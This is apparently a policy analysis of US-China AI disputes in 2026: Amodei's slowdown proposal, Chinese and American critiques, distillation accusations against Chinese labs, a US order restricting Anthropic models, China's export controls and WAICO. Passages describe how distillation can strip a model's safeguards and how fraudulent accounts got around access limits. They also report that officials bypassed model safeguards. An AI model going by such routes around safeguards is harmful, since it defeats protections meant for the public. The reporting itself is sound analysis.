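State media went much further than either ministry. The Global Times editorial said the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It also warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control" in AI development. The newspaper thus accepted the danger Amodei described but objected to his remedy.

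The Western technology site The Decoder had already used the best-known phrase in the Chinese response, "Cold War playbook", about Amodei's June essay in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the most serious criticism in Global Times. He said Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict the chips, computing power and models China can use. This complaint is about the essay's proposals, so it would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

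### Commercial motives and what the plan costs Anthropic

Other Chinese critics think Amodei is protecting his business. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), published in a state newspaper in May, had already made that argument in response to the *2028* paper. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to preserve his company's advantage. Anthropic does face Chinese competition. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the model as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

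The *2028* paper supports Xiao's argument more than anything in the September essay does. In the future Anthropic prefers, Chinese companies no longer compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", which would strongly favor American AI companies.

The researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the timing of Anthropic's call for a pause. Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. It called for the pause on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The researchers noted too that the evidence of danger also serves as advertising. Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adopting, which might both worry regulators and attract investors.

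The timing is weak evidence because Anthropic publishes warnings about AI so often that one was likely to fall close to any filing. Fudan University's researchers also pointed out that Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. His answer in September was convenient for him but reasonable. He said the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so they would have had little use for the extra time.

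The second Fudan paper makes a better argument about regulation. Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing, so a law requiring such tests would cost it little and burden smaller rivals heavily. The paper concludes that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other, which can be true even if Amodei means what he says.

Some of Anthropic's decisions have cost it money. In September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models. According to Li's *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用* (roughly, "Commercial hype! US AI model threatens to ban Chinese companies"), an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the US military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government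 labelled the company a security risk, and Anthropic said this would cost it billions.

The Fudan researchers treat the military dispute as part of Anthropic's public image. The dispute may have helped that image, but if even a loss of billions counts as marketing, no sacrifice could be evidence against a commercial motive. Anthropic's stance in the dispute and its refusal to serve Chinese customers both suggest that it wants something besides profit, but they don't show that it wants to prevent an AI catastrophe. A company that only wanted to hold China back would also have refused those customers.

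The commitment to embedded evaluators is more relevant to whether Anthropic's safety concerns are sincere. Outsiders would see how Anthropic trains its models and could report its accidents while it prepares to sell shares, and a company hiding poor safety work would be reluctant to allow that. Even Shultz, who dislikes the rest of the essay's approach to China, welcomed the idea, though he expected the evaluators to run into obstruction. But evaluators would not slow Anthropic down. Limiting its own pace would hurt the company most, and it offered to do that only together with its rivals. Amodei also asked governments to make the other companies accept evaluators, which would remove any disadvantage to Anthropic.

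Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but in September he and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay. They probably wouldn't both support a plan whose main purpose was to help Anthropic compete against them, so their endorsements are also some evidence against that motive. But every leading American company would benefit from rules that held back cheaper Chinese competitors.

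Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that Chinese analysts rely too much on financial motives to explain American behaviour. Last summer Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance who works in and around AI that Amodei believes democracy is better than dictatorship, that AI will make countries far more powerful, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead. The acquaintance was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

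If Zhang is right, Beijing has little reason to feel relieved. Opening China's market might change the mind of a company that lobbies for chip controls to protect its sales, but someone who sincerely believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world will keep asking for the controls.

### The charge that a slowdown is a gift to China

Amodei's American critics suspected instead that his plan would help China. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to The Straits Times and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

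Trump's objection works against a slowdown with no limit, but under Amodei's proposal American companies would end the slowdown before China caught up. Timing that is difficult because the size of the American lead is hard to measure. In May Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. If officials believe the lead is eight months when it is really four, American companies could fall behind while following the plan.

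Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that, even with the limit, the United States could keep the most capable models and still lose much of the world market to China. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger. Rules that require every model to have an owner who can recall it would in practice stop American companies from releasing open-weight models. Chinese companies already lead in these models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

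Some Americans share the Chinese suspicion about business motives. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said in June that Anthropic was using fear to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Xiao said almost exactly the same thing in September. Since Sacks was very unlikely to be defending Beijing, the charge deserves an answer on its merits, even when it appears in Chinese state media.

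### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei argued for combining a lead with negotiation on the grounds that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He hoped for an extra year or two to spend on safety, which a lead of several months would not allow but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted in May would. On this reasoning, the chip controls are part of the safety plan because they make a longer slowdown possible.

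Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the US lead over China, to gain time for managing the risks and to increase American leverage.

If the United States uses its lead to take more time on safety, it no longer has that lead. But Amodei promised that the slowdown would not sacrifice America's lead, and he expected the measures against China to widen it over the next three to five years. The lead can widen during a slowdown only if China slows down more than the United States does.

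To use invented figures, suppose that American companies start six months ahead and slow down enough that over three years they make only two years' worth of progress at today's pace. For their lead to grow to 18 months, Chinese companies could make only one year's worth of progress in the same period. The American companies would give up 12 months of progress and the Chinese companies 24. Any plan that slows American companies but widens their lead must slow Chinese companies even more. American companies would choose to slow down, while export controls would force Chinese companies to do so.

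### Why China would join

Under Amodei's third step, the American controls stay whether or not China agrees to slow down, and agreeing would slow its companies more than the controls already do. Agreement is therefore the worse choice for China unless it reduces the danger from AI enough to be worth the loss, or Washington gives something in return.

Anthropic expected the lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over strategic competition and trade as well as AI safety. Linking these issues gives Beijing a reason to suspect that safety talks in which it was the weaker party would soon turn to other subjects. Leverage also works only if the stronger country is willing to trade away some of its advantage, but in the future Anthropic prefers, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

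Anthropic's June report cited the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles, to argue that rivals can verify an agreement. The treaty is a fair precedent for verification, but it held both countries to the same limit of zero. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits while remaining well behind.

Bauschard, who agrees that the United States should not simply stop while China continues, warns that a large American lead could even be dangerous, because Beijing might act before it became permanent, for example against Taiwan. The Straits Times letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

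People in China also find the argument for racing persuasive. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that if he worked more slowly, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is grotesque, but it closely resembles Amodei's argument that the wrong people must not get the most advanced AI first.

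Cooperation is still possible, since an AI that escapes control could harm China as much as anyone. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer expects that Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Narrower agreements are easier because they do not require either country to accept second place. Amodei told CBS News that the two governments could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons.

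## Disputes over access to AI models

Unauthorised distillation is one of the practices that Amodei wanted Washington to stop. American companies say it lets Chinese developers copy an American model's abilities without its safeguards. Governments cited security twice more in 2026 when they moved to restrict access to AI. In June Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and in October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

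### How distillation works

A developer sends prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, collects its answers and throws away the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability the student gives to the words the teacher chose, for example from 10% to 80%. Over millions of words, the student picks up some of the teacher's skill as well as its phrasing.

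A small example is a paper that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model made by Alibaba. Reuters found the paper in an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

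The dispute is over whose models a developer may distil, not over distillation itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

### The American accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

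DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total. That is still 30 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used, so the small share does not make the charge trivial. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders cannot check these claims without Anthropic's account records.

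On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

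Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the American models they listed include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant its later updates to both models, but in that case GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not evidence of how DeepSeek built the originals.

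### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original model from helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible. If a developer collects only answers about coding, the training data will contain no refusals of dangerous requests. The distilled model also lacks the monitoring that lets a company spot and ban malicious customers, and nobody can recall it once its weights are released openly.

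Anthropic gave no test results to support the claim. A good experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them on another model's answers, and compare how they respond to dangerous requests. CAISI's jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model cannot settle the question, because DeepSeek may have done little safety training of its own. A Chinese company that reached the same abilities without copying another model would also have to add safeguards.

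A model's refusals also limit what another model can learn from its answers. Claude should refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, and a refusal contains no instructions to copy. Anthropic says the laboratories wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Those skills could help a hacker, so the argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

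Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to build the kind of safeguard Beijing requires.

In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American critics treat a similar concern with political content as a sign of bad faith when it comes from Beijing.

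In the summary of their September advisory, the security agencies cited a threat to "U.S. technological leadership" but did not mention copied models losing their safeguards. They advised companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make copying less useful. An official worried mainly about unsafe Chinese models would hesitate to recommend this, since worse training data could make those models less reliable. The safety argument therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, while the agencies were open about protecting an American lead.

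### China's answers

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has denied the charge and also said the practice is normal. On 27 July it said the accusations had no factual basis, because Chinese companies release their models very soon after American ones and already lead in some abilities, such as coding the visible parts of websites.

The three agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, took it offline three days later and restored it around 1 July. Moonshot released K3 in July, which left too little time to build a whole model from Fable 5's answers. But Fable 5 may still have improved K3, because developers can add a teacher model's answers in the last weeks of training, and MiniMax reportedly switched to a new teacher within a day.

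The day after the advisory, the ministry replied again in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the charge had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and that developers everywhere use distillation to let models learn from one another. The two claims are consistent only if the ministry was denying the scale of the copying or its illegality. Chinese officials had been less categorical in private, at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

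The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) does describe prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the makers published those models for others to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. Anthropic does not sell to China, so Chinese laboratories reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The ministry did not address the fake accounts, though it did call American companies' regional restrictions unfair.

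The ministry offered to discuss the matter in the planned government talks on AI and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. This tied talks about the dangers of AI to a commercial dispute.

### How much distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

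The documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but they can't show how much of the gap it closed. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

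Anthropic cited distillation to defend the chip controls. It argued that much of China's rapid progress came from copying American models, so the progress does not show that the controls have failed, and that copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. That may be right, but on this reasoning no rate of Chinese progress could count against the controls, because slow progress would be evidence that they work and fast progress would be evidence of copying. The claim can be tested if American companies manage to stop the copying, because Chinese progress should then slow sharply.

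### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). This also cut off Americans, presumably because the company had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

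The department cited national security. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026) and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). By 1 July the department had lifted the order, still without explaining it (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

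Nationality is a poor guide to this danger, because if users can talk a model out of its safeguards, American criminals can do it as easily as foreign ones. The sensible remedy is to withdraw the model from everyone until its maker fixes it. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but the department had no comparable power to stop a company from serving Americans. Officials who wanted the models offline quickly may have restricted foreigners' access because that was the only power they had.

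The order makes little sense as a way to contain China, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies. The new burden fell mainly on Anthropic's customers in other countries, including American allies. The order may have interrupted access for Chinese laboratories that used resellers, but only for about three weeks. A domestic motive is also possible, given the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. No reason for the order was published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a safety measure or a continuation of that dispute.

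Anthropic objected to the June order and could not sell its two newest models while it lasted, so the order is a poor example of the overlap between safety claims and commercial interests that the Fudan researchers saw at the company.

Chinese officials were already worried that models like Mythos could make cyberattacks much more powerful, and Chinese companies wanted versions of their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In July, weeks after the American order, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The American order may have served as a precedent, though the discussions could have begun before it.

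### China's draft export list

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that cannot be exported or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and continually modify malicious software. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for AI tools that find security flaws in software, for voice recognition, and for designs that stack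 AI chips or pack them closely together.

MOFCOM's spokesperson told Xinhua how the rules would treat different ways of sharing AI:

| Way of sharing AI | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a connection to their own software | No licence needed |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | No licence needed |
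| A developer releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A company installs a restricted model locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use the malicious-software technology against power grids, military systems or government networks, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. This justification is much closer to a concern about catastrophic risk than anything in the American chip rule of 2022. The controls also suit the danger from malicious software, because such a tool can do harm wherever it goes.

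The fit is worse for most of the other items. If a tool for finding security flaws is too dangerous to export freely, an automatic licence to publish it worldwide is hard to justify. Access through a website is easier to defend because the developer can watch for misuse and ban users, but a foreign hacker can still use the model. These exemptions would protect the technology better than they would prevent its misuse, and they would leave Chinese companies free to sell their services abroad. The same list also includes solar-cell production, which does not raise concerns about loss of human control.

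Chinese analysts told the Global Times that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports it as well, so it must stop core technologies from leaking out. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the list would prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. They described a policy that changes with China's technological position, which makes it harder to see Beijing's earlier objections to export controls as principled.

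In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce again accused Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and imposing "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the enforcement of American rules on companies in other countries. The complaint about national security also applies to China's own export control list, at least to its coverage of solar technology. In published answers, the ministry defended the list by saying that all major economies control such exports and that China followed international practice, but Washington could defend its chip rules on the same grounds.

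The other complaints apply less well to the draft, which covers transfers out of China but not products that foreign companies build elsewhere. The ministry said the draft was not aimed at any country, while the American chip limits single out China. The ministry also promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The list would favour some countries, however. The ministry promised extra "convenience and support" for technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects and training. Governments that want easier access to Chinese AI would therefore have a reason to join, whatever they think of Beijing's ideas about safety.

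## China's plans for global AI governance and the charge of seeking influence

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) grew out of three years of Chinese proposals for governing AI. The first proposal included China's complaint about American export controls, along with promises about safety and sharing AI with poorer countries. Western officials call the effort a bid for influence. They are largely right, but the governments that joined WAICO also had their own reasons for joining.

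### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a summit for the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. The US had tightened its export controls on chips the day before. Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative earlier, so it was not a reply to the new rule, but it could have been a reply to the first chip controls, introduced a year before.

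The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry named no country, but the wording clearly fits the American chip controls. A government that endorsed the initiative for its safety principles would also be taking China's side in a trade dispute, so the United States could hardly sign. China stopped short of linkage, which would have meant refusing to discuss safety until it could buy chips.

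The initiative's safety principles are reasonable. The ministry wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and it called for a risk-based testing system. It asked governments to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and major countries to be "prudent and responsible" about military uses. These are concerns about catastrophic risk, and China put them in writing less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. But the initiative sets no thresholds or deadlines and names nobody to check compliance.

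On sovereignty, the ministry said that anyone supplying AI to another country must obey that country's laws. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". That wording is broad enough for an African government to object to foreign deepfakes during an election, and for another government to object to a chatbot that answers questions about its leader's wealth. The word *anquan* is similarly broad, since it means both safety and security.

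Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, along with the United States and 26 other countries. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. China accepted that language in a document another government had drafted, though it has given more space to development in its own proposals.

### Two texts on development

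China's next proposal was a UN resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. On 1 July, the General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote. The resolution applies only to non-military AI and is not binding. Its safety content is limited to a general call for trustworthy systems. It restates the complaint about export controls more mildly, as a request for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

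That wording was mild enough for the United States to support. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, more than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. But Fu also used the occasion to attack a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could cooperate on a text that required no concessions from either while their dispute over technology continued.

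On 26 July 2025 China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI an "international public good". Most of its 13 points concern development, including data centres, electricity, open-source software and technical standards. One point, on safety, asks but does not oblige governments to assess risks, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and make AI services traceable so that they are harder to misuse. This is more practical than anything in the 2023 initiative, since two governments could start sharing information about threats without agreeing on much else.

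Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO the same day, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Li also raised the complaint about export controls in his speech, listing the short supply of chips among the obstacles to AI and warning that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

### What WAICO is

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement had 38 signatories by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

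SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Cuba, but not India or any member of the G7 group of rich democracies. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population, but national population figures add up to about 40%. China alone has more than two-fifths of the 37 countries' combined population.

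A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian specialist who sits on an expert council on the BRICS countries, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (roughly, "The intellectual majority") that the agreement gives each member one vote. The Council is meant to decide by consensus and, if that fails, apparently by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, 26 votes could pass a decision and 13 could block one, so on paper China could lose a vote.

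Sytnik also notes that most countries discuss the rules for AI, while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. Giving each country one vote does not change who controls these. A Council majority could adopt a plan for shared data centres, but it would probably still need Chinese companies to build them.

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building capacity, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither list includes inspecting laboratories, setting limits on dangerous models or punishing a member. WAICO also covers only civilian uses of AI, which excludes military use by China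 or any other country.

WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, and it is unclear how it will pay for its work. If China pays for most of the Secretariat as well as hosting it, other members will find it harder to overrule China, even if the voting rules allow it.

The day after the signing, Xi compared AI development to "a symphony of international cooperation" and rejected "a solo performance by a single country", Stanciuc reported. He also said China would keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The conference issued two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). On 23 July China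 released a position paper for a UN meeting in New York, arguing that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in technology.

China's main texts cover the three subjects as follows:

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Development and access | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Human control, testing by level of risk, action against misuse by terrorists | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source release, no monopolies or exclusive groups | Suppliers obey local law and do not interfere in other countries' social order |
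| UN resolution, July 2024 | General call for safe and trustworthy AI | Training, shared technology, non-discriminatory business environment | Help that fits each country's needs and priorities |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment, shared information on threats, emergency response | Data centres, data, open-source software, common standards | Respect for sovereignty as a general principle |
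| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | General aims of reducing risk and promoting safe AI | Training, joint research, matching suppliers with buyers | Respect for national sovereignty |

The clauses on catastrophic risk were most specific in 2023 and 2025, when China was stating principles. They became vaguer when it created WAICO, which might have acted on them. The vaguer wording may have been necessary to attract members, because a country with no frontier models gains little from rules about them and a good deal from training and cheap software. Whatever the reason, WAICO as founded is mainly a development organisation.

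### The Western charge

The US government makes this charge in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, three days before Li proposed WAICO. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration complains that too much of the work on AI at the UN, the G7 and several other organisations promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or was influenced by Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". The plan tells the State and Commerce Departments to promote approaches to governance that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

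Only the complaint about surveillance standards is about China, and there is evidence for it. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Such standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt them as policy. A company that helps write a standard can make sure its own cameras already comply. If the standard also describes how to store and search people's faces, a government that adopts it gets a design for surveillance. WAICO's role in harmonising standards could give Chinese companies another place to help write such standards, though no WAICO standard exists yet.

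WAICO's design also fits Wong and Fedasiuk's worry that Chinese standards would help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. An organisation that matches countries needing AI with suppliers will send many of those countries to China, which has far more to sell than any other member. But Chinese companies were winning these users without WAICO. Stanciuc reported that Alibaba's Qwen had far more downloads in 2026 than two American families of open models, Google's Gemma (418 million) and Meta's Llama (227 million). WAICO may add contracts for data centres and government systems, which earn more than free downloads and are harder to drop.

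In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary US standards, saw in the plan an "ambition to shape global AI governance". China does not hide that ambition. The more serious complaint is that China is building a rival to existing bodies. SESEC describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, wrote that WAICO would shape governance "outside the United Nations system".

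WAICO is not a UN body, which fits poorly with the 2023 initiative, in which China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. Beijing can reply that WAICO says it will support the UN, and that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. His approval makes it harder to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN, but a government that wanted AI governed only through the UN would not have needed to found another organisation.

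### Washington's objection to global governance

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier, the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it. Kratsios's objection would apply to both even if China had never proposed anything, so American opposition to UN governance is not simply a response to China.

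Kratsios wanted countries to rely instead on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". The phrase would also fit in a Chinese government statement, though the two governments mean different things by it. Kratsios was defending American companies against foreign regulators, while China also has control of information in mind. But neither government wants an international body that could give orders to its AI developers.

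If the United States takes no part in governing AI through the UN, governments that want common rules will have fewer alternatives to China's proposals. American officials may have good reasons to dislike what the UN would produce, but they cannot expect developing countries to wait until the United States finds a forum it prefers.

### What developing countries say they gain

WAICO's members publicly give mostly development-related reasons for joining. Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology said that joining reflected its commitment to AI and would strengthen its partnerships abroad (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). RCC, six of whose members joined, hoped for rules that also take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

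Such statements are diplomatic, and governments rarely say publicly that they joined an organization to please a creditor. Still, the wish for access to technology is plausible. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted only 18 close partners of the United States from its limits on advanced chips, and none of them has joined WAICO. Officials in Kenya or Brazil could see without Beijing's prompting that Washington could ration computing power. The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but a government planning a data centre has to consider that a later administration might introduce a similar one.

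WAICO membership is also a poor sign of loyalty to Beijing. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya was a founding member of a network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024 without China. Vietnam, which disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These governments seem to be joining several groups, which is sensible for countries that buy their AI from abroad and want more than one supplier.

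### American influence through AI coalitions

The United States seeks influence in the same way. *America's AI Action Plan* proposes exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", and warns that the others will turn to rivals. Any American objection to China tying standards to exports would therefore also apply to US policy.

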